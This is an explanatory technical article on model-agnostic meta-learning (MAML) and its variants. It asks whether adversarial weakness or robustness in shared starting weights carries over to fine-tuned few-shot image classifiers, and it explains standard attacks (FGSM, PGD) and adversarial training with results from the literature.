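# Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) and whether a shared initialisation passes on adversarial weakness

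## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to inherit a weakness?

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) trains a neural network so that it can later learn a new task from very few examples. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the method. The training produces a set of starting weights for the network, which a few small updates on a new task's examples turn into a working model. Anyone can begin from the same starting weights, so one set may produce many models, one per task.

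The shared starting weights may be weak to adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. Does a model fine-tuned from those weights inherit the weakness? If the weights were trained to resist such inputs, does the model inherit the resistance?

### Learning from five pictures

Few-shot learning means learning to classify from a handful of labelled examples per class. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, described the test format that later work on MAML uses. In an N-way K-shot task, the model receives K labelled examples from each of N classes that were absent from its training data, and must then sort further examples into those classes.

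In a 5-way 1-shot task on photographs, the model gets five labelled pictures, say of a teapot, a beetle, a violin, a bus and a fox. These five are the support set. New photographs of the same five kinds of thing make up the query set, which measures how well the model has learned. Guessing among N classes scores 1/N, here 20%. The pictures often come from miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 colour images of 84 by 84 pixels, in 100 classes, which Vinyals and colleagues took from the much larger ImageNet collection. They trained on 80 of the classes and tested on the other 20.

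Fine-tuning is the learning that happens on the support set. Write θ for the starting weights and $L_S(\theta)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's answers on the support set get worse. One step of fine-tuning is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_S(\theta).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_S$ gives, for every weight, the direction in which the loss rises. Each step moves the weights the other way, scaled by the learning rate α, and a few such steps produce the fine-tuned model θ'. The next task starts again from θ, so two fine-tuned models differ only in their last few steps. MAML finds a suitable θ by running this procedure on many training tasks. We can divide the network into a feature extractor, the layers that turn a picture into a list of features, and a head, the final layer that turns those features into class scores.

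### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

Digital images commonly store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget ε limits how far an attacker may change each value. At ε = 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. At 2/255, it must stay between 118 and 122. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) uses attacks at 8/255, while *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) mostly uses 2/255, so their results are not directly comparable.

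*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes can do harm. Suppose a unit in the network adds up n input values, each multiplied by a weight, and the weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum shifts by εmn. A miniImageNet picture has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum shifts by about 664m. Moving 664 values of average weight across their entire range, all in the harmful direction, would have the same effect. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less, because its effects mostly cancel. Real networks are not weighted sums, but the paper argues that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

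Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from this:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta', x, y)\right).$$

Here x is the picture and y its true label. The gradient is now with respect to the picture, and the weights stay fixed. Its sign at each pixel value shows whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss, and the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that does.

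FGSM trusts one gradient for the whole distance, and the loss may bend along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many shorter steps and looks again after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\!\left(x^{t} + \beta \,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta', x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of size β. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then brings any value that differs from the original picture by more than ε back within that limit, and the attacker computes a new gradient at the resulting point. Goldblum and colleagues used 20 steps with β = 2/255.

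Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attacker has altered them, using a stated attack at a stated ε. In a few-shot test, the attacker normally alters the query images after the model has been fine-tuned on clean support images.

Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a network for CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 but only 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. The number of classes also affects how to interpret the score. A model that gives every picture the same label scores 20% on balanced 5-way tasks, and no attack can lower that score because the model ignores its input. Some of the small networks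 that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD did end up giving one fixed answer. A robust accuracy of 20% on five classes may therefore mean very little unless the clean accuracy is well above it.

The CIFAR10 network got its resistance from adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs in place of, or beside, clean ones. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

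The inner maximum is the highest loss that a perturbation δ, with no entry larger than ε, can cause in the current network. The outer minimum is taken over the weights, to make the average of these worst-case losses low. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch of pictures and then takes an ordinary training step on the altered batch. This is slow, and it lowers accuracy on clean pictures from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training for the same architecture.

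### Three claims under one word

Somebody who says that a model "inherited a vulnerability" may mean one of two different things, and inherited resistance is a separate claim again.

- *Inherited sensitivity*: the fine-tuned model is easy to attack because the features it took from the starting weights are easy to attack. This is a claim about causes.
- *Transferred perturbation*: an altered picture that an attacker made with one model, such as the starting weights or a sibling, also fools another. This is a claim about particular pictures, and it matters to an attacker who cannot get at the victim's own weights.
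- *Inherited robustness*: resistance that somebody trained into the starting weights is still there after clean fine-tuning, that is, fine-tuning on unaltered support examples.

A toy example shows how they can differ. Suppose feature extractors can measure faint striping, faint chequering and the outline of the object in a picture. Each measurement is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the head classifies by the sign. Within the budget, an attacker can change the striping measurement by 3, or the chequering measurement by 3 without affecting the striping, but can change the outline measurement by only 0.2.

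Fine-tuned models can inherit a weakness from their starting weights even if adversarial perturbations don't transfer between them. Suppose the starting weights measure two fragile features, striping and chequering, and one fine-tuned model relies on striping while its sibling relies on chequering. An attacker with access to either model can flip its answers by changing the input so that the feature it relies on is measured differently. But a perturbation made on one model doesn't change the feature the other relies on, so it doesn't flip the other's answers.

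Now suppose the starting weights detect only the outline. Two owners fine-tune all the layers for a long time on similar pictures in which striping happens to predict the class, and both networks learn to use the striping. Perturbations then transfer between the two models, although neither inherited its weakness from the starting weights. If the owners had stopped after a few clean steps, both models would still classify by outline. They would have inherited robustness, because the starting weights had no fragile feature that a transferable perturbation could exploit.

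In real networks, sensitivity and transfer often occur together, but the distinction still matters in practice. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 86.0% accuracy on images altered by 7 steps of PGD when the attack was computed on an ordinarily trained copy. When the same attack was computed on the network itself, accuracy fell to 50.0%. An evaluator who tested only transferred perturbations would have thought the network much safer than it was.

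### Why a vulnerable model proves nothing by itself

If a model fine-tuned from published starting weights loses most of its accuracy under attack, that does not show that it inherited the weakness, because ordinary networks can fail in the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained a plain digit classifier from scratch that reached 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM (with a much larger perturbation limit, 0.3 of the brightness range). Testing for inheritance requires comparing the fine-tuned model with a similar model of different origin under the same attack.

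*ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness* (Zhang, Sang and colleagues, 2021) tests this for conventional pre-training. It compares networks pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on seven smaller datasets with networks of the same design trained on those datasets from scratch. CIFAR10 gives the clearest comparison because clean accuracy was nearly equal, at 95.54% for the fine-tuned network and 95.44% for the one trained from scratch. Under ten steps of PGD at the smaller of the paper's two budgets (ε = 0.5 on its scale), accuracy was 1.34% for the fine-tuned network and 57.33% for the one trained from scratch. The origin of the weights is the natural explanation for this gap.

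At four times the budget the gap nearly disappears, with the model trained from scratch scoring 1.14% and the fine-tuned model 0.00%. A tester who used only this stronger attack would wrongly conclude that origin makes no difference, because the attack defeats both models almost completely. A comparison therefore needs a budget at which at least one of the models can still get some answers right. Zhang and colleagues also tried three other attack settings. Across all four settings and seven datasets, the fine-tuned model did worse in 26 of 28 comparisons.

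Testing for inheritance through transfer requires a control, because networks with different designs, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. Two models fine-tuned from the same initialisation might therefore fail on the same picture for reasons unrelated to that initialisation. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by using the pre-trained network alone to compute a universal perturbation, a fixed pattern that misleads a model on most pictures. Adding the pattern clearly hurt the performance of the fine-tuned models but hardly affected models trained from scratch. This difference is much better evidence of inheritance than transfer alone.

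These comparisons concern ordinary pre-training with full training sets, and they don't carry over to MAML unchanged, because nobody can train a useful image network from scratch on five pictures. Without learned features, Vinyals and colleagues got 23.0% on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet by matching raw pixels, against 20% for guessing. The sensible control in the few-shot case is a different set of starting weights, such as those from ordinary supervised training, which Wang and colleagues compared with MAML's. This control can show whether MAML's weights are worse than others, but not how a model trained from scratch would have behaved, since that model would be too inaccurate to be worth attacking.

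### One starting point, many owners

The question matters in practice because pre-training is expensive and most people download a pre-trained network instead of training their own. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) studied how this helps attackers. They produced 352 image classifiers from 21 publicly available feature extractors and tested about 20,000 pairings of attack and target. One of their attacks needs only the public extractor, with no knowledge of the victim's task, training data or head. It runs PGD on an image to push its features as far as possible from those of the original.

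This attack beat a black-box method, which can only send pictures to the victim and look at the answers. However, the black-box method was limited to ten queries per picture, and Arakelyan and colleagues say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. It is more worrying that the attack often did nearly as well as one with full access to the victim. Attacks built from sibling models were much less effective when the victim's owner had fine-tuned all the weights instead of just the head, which is relevant because MAML in its original form fine-tunes all the weights. But none of the 21 extractors came from MAML, and the owners in these experiments had whole datasets to fine-tune on.

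Goldblum and colleagues note that organisations already use few-shot systems, and that the people who run them may not know how robust their models are. An owner with five labelled pictures would struggle to find out, because measuring robust accuracy requires labelled test pictures, and the owner turned to few-shot learning because labelled pictures were scarce.

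## How does MAML learn starting weights that fine-tune quickly?

MAML makes fine-tuning part of training, whereas ordinary pre-training makes a network good at its training tasks and leaves fine-tuning for later. In MAML, the trainer fine-tunes the network on many practice tasks, checks how well each fine-tuned model does, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of fine-tuning works better.

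### The inner and outer loops

In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, the trainer starts from random weights θ and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a few tasks from the training classes. For 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, this means four tasks at a time.
2. For each task i, fine-tune on the support set: $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)$. On miniImageNet the trainer takes five such steps with α = 0.01.
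3. Measure the loss of each fine-tuned model on its query set, $L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$, using 15 pictures per class.
4. Change the starting weights to reduce the sum of those losses: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_{Q_i}(\theta_i')$, where β is a second learning rate.

Step 2 is the inner loop and step 4 is the outer loop. The trainer then discards the fine-tuned models. On miniImageNet, the cycle runs 60,000 times. After training, a new task requires only fine-tuning, for which Finn and colleagues took ten steps instead of the five they used during training.

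With one inner step, the whole procedure minimises

$$\sum_i L_{Q_i}\!\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_{S_i}(\theta)\right).$$

This sum doesn't include the loss of θ before the step, so the starting weights may do badly on every task, as long as one gradient step on a task produces weights that do well on it.

The query pictures must be different from the support pictures, since otherwise the outer loop would reward memorising. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, tested this with a simplified form of MAML on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. They measured the outer loop's loss on examples from the same pool as the inner loop's. Accuracy held up for four inner steps and fell from the fifth, when the outer loop began to reuse examples the model had just trained on. No choice of step size fixed this. The problem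 did not arise with separate examples.

### The gradient of the loss after fine-tuning

Step 4 contains a complication. The query loss depends on θ', but the trainer needs its gradient with respect to θ. For one task and one inner step, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta') = \left(\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla L_Q(\theta').$$

Since $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_S(\theta)$, differentiating once more gives $\partial\theta'/\partial\theta = I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)$. This matrix is symmetric, so the transpose changes nothing, and the result is the meta-gradient:

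$$\nabla_\theta L_Q(\theta') = \left(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_S(\theta)\right) \nabla L_Q(\theta').$$

The factor on the right is an ordinary gradient at the fine-tuned weights θ'. It shows how θ' should have been different, and the matrix on the left converts that into a change in θ. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and $\nabla^2 L_S$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the support loss. The Hessian describes curvature, or how fast the slope changes as the weights move.

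The matrix multiplies the gradient by 1 − αh along a direction in which the support loss has curvature h. If h is near 0, the factor is close to 1, because shifting the starting point shifts the fine-tuned model by about as much. If the loss is a parabola with h = 1/α, the factor is 0, because one inner step reaches the bottom from anywhere and moving the starting point makes no difference. If h is higher still, the inner step overshoots and the factor is negative. The second-derivative term therefore lets the outer loop account for how much of any error fine-tuning would have fixed anyway.

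With several inner steps the meta-gradient contains one such matrix per step, all multiplied together.

When α is small, a different approximation makes the objective easier to read:

$$L_Q(\theta') \approx L_Q(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_Q(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_S(\theta).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second lowers the total when the support and query gradients point the same way, so a step that helps with the five labelled pictures also helps with new pictures of the same things. Nichol and colleagues derived this result from a Taylor expansion and used it to explain why MAML and its simpler variants work.

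Computing the second derivatives takes extra time and memory. The miniImageNet network of Finn and colleagues has four convolutional layers with 32 filters each, or about 33,000 weights, so its full Hessian would have over a billion entries. MAML doesn't need to compute the full Hessian, because it only uses the Hessian's product with one vector, which standard software can compute with an extra backward pass. But it also has to store every step of the inner loop to differentiate through it. In *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) found that memory use grew in proportion to the number of inner steps, and that about 16 steps filled a 12 GB graphics card even with a four-layer network.

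First-order MAML avoids this computation by replacing the matrix with the identity matrix $I$. The outer loop then uses $\nabla L_Q(\theta')$ directly, as if any change to the starting weights changed the fine-tuned weights by the same amount. It still takes this gradient after fine-tuning, unlike training on all tasks at once.

### A worked example with two tasks

The following example has one weight θ and two tasks, each with loss ½a(θ − c)², where c is the best weight for the task and a is the curvature. The first task has a = 1 and c = 0, and the second has a = 3 and c = 4. Within each task, the support and query losses are equal, and α = 0.2.

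The gradient of each loss is a(θ − c), so one inner step gives

$$\theta' - c = (1 - \alpha a)(\theta - c).$$

The distance to the best weight shrinks to 0.8 of its original size on the first task and to 0.4 on the second. Each training method stops where the sum of its gradients over the two tasks is zero.

Joint training, which minimises the plain sum of the two losses, uses a(θ − c):

$$\theta + 3(\theta - 4) = 4\theta - 12 = 0, \quad \theta = 3.$$

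First-order MAML uses the gradient after the inner step, a(θ' − c) = a(1 − αa)(θ − c):

$$0.8\,\theta + 1.2(\theta - 4) = 2\theta - 4.8 = 0, \quad \theta = 2.4.$$

Full MAML multiplies by 1 − αa once more, which gives a(1 − αa)²(θ − c):

$$0.64\,\theta + 0.48(\theta - 4) = 1.12\,\theta - 1.92 = 0, \quad \theta \approx 1.71.$$

| Starting point | Total loss before fine-tuning | Total loss after one step |
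|---|---|---|
| Joint training, θ = 3 | 6.00 | 3.12 |
| First-order MAML, θ = 2.4 | 6.72 | 2.46 |
| Full MAML, θ ≈ 1.71 | 9.31 | 2.19 |

Joint training settles close to the second task's optimum because that task's loss rises steeply with distance. But the steep loss also produces a large gradient, so fine-tuning covers most of that distance, and the first task is the one that needs a good starting point. First-order MAML accounts for the shorter distance that remains after the step, but ignores that moving θ by 1 moves the second task's fine-tuned weight by only 0.4. Full MAML accounts for both. Of the three methods, its starting point performs worst before fine-tuning and best after one step.

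The contrast grows with more inner steps. Five steps on the second task close 99% of the distance to its solution from any starting point, and full MAML would place θ at about 0.01, very close to the first task's solution.

First-order MAML stops at 2.4 even though the true meta-gradient there is 0.77, summed over the two tasks. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar, 2019) proves that first-order MAML can stop short in a similar way in general. Under the paper's assumptions, full MAML can bring the meta-gradient as close to zero as the trainer likes. The first-order version is guaranteed only to reach a value of order ασ, where α is the inner learning rate and σ measures how much the gradients of different tasks disagree. If the inner learning rate is small or the tasks are alike, the first-order version does almost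 as well as full MAML.

The same weights appear in linear regression. Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, call a task hard if gradient descent solves it slowly, which in this setting means low curvature. They show that joint training and MAML both end at a weighted average of the tasks' solutions. Joint training weights each solution in proportion to its task's curvature ρ, while MAML weights it in proportion to ρ(1 − αρ)², apart from a term for sampling noise.

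According to Collins and colleagues, MAML does much better than joint training only if some tasks are clearly harder than others, and the solutions of the hard tasks lie close together and far from those of the easy ones. In one simulated case of this kind, where the hard tasks had a fifth of the curvature of the easy ones, joint training left about three times as much excess error as MAML. If all tasks are equally hard, the two methods learn the same starting weights.

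### What the 2017 experiments found

Finn and colleagues first tested MAML on a regression problem. Each task was a sine wave with its own amplitude and phase, and a network with two hidden layers of 40 units had to predict the whole curve from a few points on it. They trained the network with MAML, using one inner step on ten points. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on all the waves together and then fine-tuned it with a carefully chosen step size.

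Given five points from a new wave, the MAML network had a mean squared error of 0.67 after one step and 0.35 after ten, compared with 2.41 and 2.19 for the conventionally pre-trained network. The MAML network could also fill in half of a curve when all its points came from the other half. It kept improving after the first step, although its training had included only one step.

Joint training fails here because the same input has a different right answer on every wave, so the network learns the average. Nichol and colleagues, who drew the phases from the full circle, pointed out that this average is zero everywhere. Their MAML-trained network also gave roughly zero before fine-tuning, but it had different hidden features, from which a few fine-tuning steps could build any sine wave. Starting weights that give nearly the same answers can therefore produce very different models after fine-tuning,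 so testing the starting weights alone may reveal little about those models.

Finn and colleagues tried a simpler method of training 500 networks separately and averaging their weights. Each network fitted its own wave well, but the best version of this method had an error of 2.71 after ten steps, which is worse than joint training.

The experiments on photographs used miniImageNet, with 64 training, 12 validation and 24 test classes, a different split from that of Vinyals and colleagues. The accuracies on 5-way tasks were as follows.

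| Method | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning baseline | 28.86% | 49.79% |
| Matching networks | 43.56% | 55.31% |
| First-order MAML | 48.07% | 63.15% |
| Full MAML | 48.70% | 63.11% |

The full and first-order versions of MAML both beat every earlier method in the paper's own comparison. The difference between them is far smaller than the margin of error, which is nearly two points either way for 1-shot tasks. Since dropping the second derivatives made the network computation about 33% faster, the first-order version looks like the better choice here.

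Finn and colleagues suggested an explanation based on Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that networks of this type are locally almost linear. Such networks would have little curvature, so the missing term would be close to zero. This can only be part of the explanation, because Goodfellow and colleagues were writing about changes to the input, while the Hessian in MAML concerns changes to the weights. The inner learning rate of 0.01 probably also keeps the term small, since it multiplies the Hessian.

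The shortcut sometimes lowers accuracy. In a comparison by Nichol and colleagues, first-order MAML scored 89.4% on 20-way 1-shot Omniglot, against 95.8% for full MAML. They also noticed that in the 2017 evaluation, each model classified all of a task's query pictures at once. Batch normalisation, which rescales features by their average and spread within a batch, then passes information from one query picture to another. This raised the accuracy of their own method, Reptile, by about three percentage points on miniImageNet. MAML's published scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than they would be if the model classified one picture at a time.

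### Reptile and implicit MAML

Reptile removes the outer gradient altogether. The trainer picks a task, fine-tunes for several steps to reach weights $\tilde\theta$, and then moves the starting weights part of the way there:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\tilde\theta - \theta).$$

Here ϵ is the fraction of the distance to cover, not the limit on the size of an adversarial perturbation. The method needs neither second derivatives nor a separate query set.

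With a single inner step, Reptile is the same as joint training, and in the two-task illustration it would end at θ = 3. With five steps it would end at about 2.38. With very many steps it would end at 2, halfway between the two solutions, because each task then pulls the starting point towards its own solution with equal strength. Nichol and colleagues describe Reptile on real networks in a similar way, as moving towards a point close to the good solutions of every task. They call this argument informal and put more trust in their Taylor expansion. In that expansion, with two batches per task, the term that makes gradients agree has 2α times the weight of the ordinary loss in MAML, α times in first-order MAML and α/2 times in Reptile.

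When Reptile, like MAML, could classify all query pictures together, it reached 49.97% and 65.99% on miniImageNet, slightly above MAML, but it did slightly worse on Omniglot. *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning* (2025) uses Reptile to find people who run several accounts, on the grounds that it performs about as well as MAML and needs less computation.

Implicit MAML, from Rajeswaran and colleagues, keeps the second derivatives but changes the inner loop. Fine-tuning no longer means a fixed number of steps. It means solving

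$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L_S(\phi) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\phi - \theta\|^2,$$

where φ stands for the candidate weights. The penalty holds the fine-tuned model near the starting weights, and a larger λ holds it more tightly. In place of I − α∇²L_S(θ), the meta-gradient then contains $\left(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\nabla^2 L_S(\theta')\right)^{-1}$. This depends only on where fine-tuning ended, so the trainer can forget the path, and memory use stays the same however many steps the inner loop takes. *Learning with Limited Samples* (2022) points out the link to the original method: if a straight line replaces the support loss in this problem, the solution is a single MAML step, with α = 1/λ.

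On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, the two versions of implicit MAML reached 48.96% and 49.30% accuracy, within the margin of error of MAML's 48.70%. Implicit MAML's advantage is that it uses less memory and can fine-tune for longer.

### Where MAML stands now

Other methods have overtaken MAML on image benchmarks. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) lists miniImageNet results for methods that all use the same larger architecture, ResNet-12, with 12.4 million weights. MAML reaches 49.24% accuracy on 1-shot tasks and 58.05% on 5-shot tasks. Prototypical networks average the features of each class's support pictures and assign a new picture to the class with the nearest average. They reach 62.29% and 79.46%.

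Such tables may be unfair to MAML. Its 5-shot figure with 12.4 million weights is five points below what Finn and colleagues got in 2017 with about 33,000, which suggests that the larger version was badly tuned or that MAML works poorly with large networks. The amount of training can also matter. *ALPINE* (2026) warns that its own MAML baseline had only 250 training episodes, while published versions often use tens of thousands.

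Benchmark results also overstate how well few-shot methods work in general. In *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026) found that the usual practice of pre-training on some classes of a dataset and testing on others raised accuracy by 33.41 points over no pre-training. Pre-training on a different kind of data raised it by 23.75 points. They tested three methods that compare features, but not MAML. However, *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) cites earlier evidence that methods based on MAML also do worse when the training and test tasks come from different datasets.

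The larger change is that most people now start from a foundation model, a network pre-trained on a very large general dataset. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a paradigm shift and classes the training of such models as transfer learning because it has no inner loop. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) compares ways to adapt pre-trained image models to small datasets, from training a new head to fine-tuning every weight, but does not include MAML. *ALPINE* reports top 5-shot miniImageNet results of about 70–81%, typically from larger and often pre-trained networks. Much of that advantage over MAML's 63.11% comes from extra data and size, so it is weak evidence about which training method is better.

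Large language models can often learn a task from examples in the prompt, without weight changes. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) therefore recommends prompting for rapid adaptation of these models, and reserves formal meta-learning for other deep-learning systems and early foundation models.

MAML is still used where the data are specialised and the models small. *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining* (2026) uses it to predict how neural tissue responds to stimulation, after calibration on a limited number of samples from a new recording session. With 1,000 samples, models that began from MAML weights explained 39.7% of the variance, compared with 34.5% for models with simpler pre-training, and MAML stayed ahead at every calibration size. *Meta-learning for cosmological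 emulation* (2025) uses MAML for emulators, which are fast substitutes for slow physical calculations, and adapts them to a new problem with 100 samples. *MetaDSE* (2025) uses it to predict how processor designs will perform on unfamiliar workloads. Engineers also use it to diagnose machine faults, as in *Dynamic MAML with Efficient Multi-Scale Attention for Cross-Load Few-Shot Bearing Fault Diagnosis*.

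Some researchers apply MAML to language models. *MeTA-LoRA* (2025) applies the first-order update to LoRA parameters, which are small added matrices trained while the original weights stay fixed. Full MAML would take too much compute at that scale. *Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) uses MAML-style training to make one gradient step on a text have the same effect as putting that text in the prompt. In *Learning Dynamics of Meta-Learning in Small Model Pretraining* (2025), using MAML during pre-training improved the largest model's score on eight of nine datasets when only the head was fine-tuned afterwards. On the English dataset, for instance, the score rose from 0.366 to 0.420. For the smallest models, the changes were mixed and mostly close to zero.

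A MAML initialisation that several owners share today is therefore more likely to be a small specialised network than a general image model. Whether fine-tuned models inherit adversarial weakness is also a question for foundation models, since many owners fine-tune from the same weights, but their training lacks the outer loop that distinguishes MAML.

### The objective contains only clean loss

Standard MAML computes both the support loss in the inner loop and the query loss in the outer loop on unaltered pictures. Suppose two sets of starting weights lead to equally low query losses after fine-tuning, but an attacker can fool the models from one set with perturbations of 2/255, while the models from the other resist perturbations of 8/255. MAML's objective gives both sets the same score because it neither rewards nor penalises adversarial weakness. Robust variants therefore have to add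 attacked pictures to one or both loops.

Training on clean loss alone can still favour fragile features. In the earlier toy example, a network could classify by faint striping, which an attacker can easily change, or by the outline of the object. If striping predicts the class of the query pictures even slightly better, relying on it lowers the clean loss, so the outer loop will push the features towards striping. Mądry and colleagues also trained a plain digit classifier on clean loss alone, and its accuracy collapsed under attack. Without evidence to the contrary, the sensible guess is that MAML's starting weights have fragile features too. Whether a few steps of clean fine-tuning could remove them depends on how much those steps change the feature extractor.

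In 2017, Finn and colleagues described MAML as maximising the sensitivity of the loss on new tasks. They meant sensitivity to the weights, so that a small update brings a large improvement. This does not necessarily make a model easier to attack, because an attacker exploits sensitivity to the picture. For a model that computes a score w·x from weights w and a picture x, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is x, and the gradient with respect to the picture is w, so the first can be large while the second is small. The two are related in more complicated ways in a deep network, and only measurements on attacked pictures can show how sensitive a model is to changes in the picture after MAML training.

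## Why might a weakness in the starting weights survive fine-tuning?

Whether a weakness in the starting weights survives fine-tuning depends partly on how much the inner loop changes those weights. The original form of MAML lets the inner loop update every weight, but on the usual image benchmarks most of the change happens in the head, and the feature extractor stays almost the same.

### How much the inner loop changes

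*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) compares two explanations of MAML's success. In rapid learning, a few inner steps substantially change the features to suit each task. In feature reuse, the starting weights already contain good features, and the inner steps mostly teach the head which output stands for which class. The head has to change in either case because class numbering is arbitrary. The head's first output may stand for dogs in one task and aeroplanes in the next.

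To separate the two explanations, they trained the original four-layer network on miniImageNet using ordinary MAML, with three different random seeds. At test time they froze some of the layers, so the ten inner steps could change only the rest. The accuracies on 5-way tasks were as follows.

| Layers frozen at test time | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
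| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four, so that only the head moves | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Freezing the whole feature extractor lowers accuracy by 0.6 points on 1-shot tasks and 2.1 points on 5-shot tasks. The 5-shot drop is larger than the variation between seeds (about half a point), so the feature layers do seem to learn something useful from 25 labelled pictures, though it is still a small part of what the model has learned.

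Raghu and colleagues also compared each layer's output before and after fine-tuning. They used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the linear combinations of units in two layers that correlate best and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. The four convolutional layers scored above 0.9 and the head below 0.5. Two MAML networks trained from different seeds scored only 0.51 on average over their feature layers, so a fine-tuned model's features are much closer to those of its own starting weights than to those of another MAML run. A second similarity measure gave the same pattern, and the weights barely changed except in the head.

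These measurements used clean images, which limits what they can show about attacks. CCA also stays the same if fine-tuning multiplies a faint feature by ten, a change that could matter a lot to an attacker. The weights move only slightly during fine-tuning, which makes such a drastic change less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The features may move so little because their inner-loop gradients are so small. Chijiwa, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-ticket*, tracked these gradients in a five-layer fully connected network during MAML training on small photographs. By the end of training, the gradients in the last layer of the feature extractor had fallen to nearly zero.

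They offer a rough argument for this. With one small inner step, the meta-gradient is close to the plain gradient of the query loss at the starting weights. They assume this gradient is near zero once training has converged. Support and query pictures come from the same task, so the gradient on the support set should be near zero too.

I don't think this can be the full explanation, because convergence only makes the gradients cancel across tasks. In the two-task example of the previous section, MAML stops at θ ≈ 1.71, where the two tasks' gradients before fine-tuning are 1.71 and −6.86. The argument would also apply to the head, which clearly keeps moving. The measured fall in the gradients is stronger evidence than this explanation of it.

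### Fine-tuning only the head, or everything except the head

If the feature layers hardly change, the inner loop can skip them. Raghu and colleagues tested this with ANIL ("almost no inner loop"). The outer loop still trains the whole network, but the inner loop updates only the head, both in training and at test time. On miniImageNet, ANIL reached 46.7% accuracy on 1-shot tasks and 61.5% on 5-shot tasks, compared with 46.9% and 63.1% for MAML. It did slightly better than MAML on Omniglot. It also made each training step about 1.7 times as fast.

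NIL removes the head as well. It labels a new picture by comparing its features with those of the support pictures, and the most similar ones count most. With features from ANIL training, it scored 48.0% and 62.2%. NIL involves no fine-tuning, so any fragility in the features reaches the finished classifier unchanged. Any fragility in ANIL's feature extractor also carries over unchanged, because the extractor is identical in every model from the same starting weights.

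Theoretical work now often starts from feature reuse. For example, *Dynamics of Meta-learning Representation in the Teacher-student Scenario* (2024) analyses a first-order version of ANIL instead of full MAML because it is simpler.

*BOIL* (2020) does the opposite of ANIL. Its inner loop freezes the head and updates only the feature extractor. Because the head can't learn which output stands for which class, the features have to change until the frozen head maps the pictures of each class to the correct output. Chijiwa and colleagues note in their review of the method that BOIL beats both MAML and ANIL when the test tasks come from a different dataset than the training tasks.

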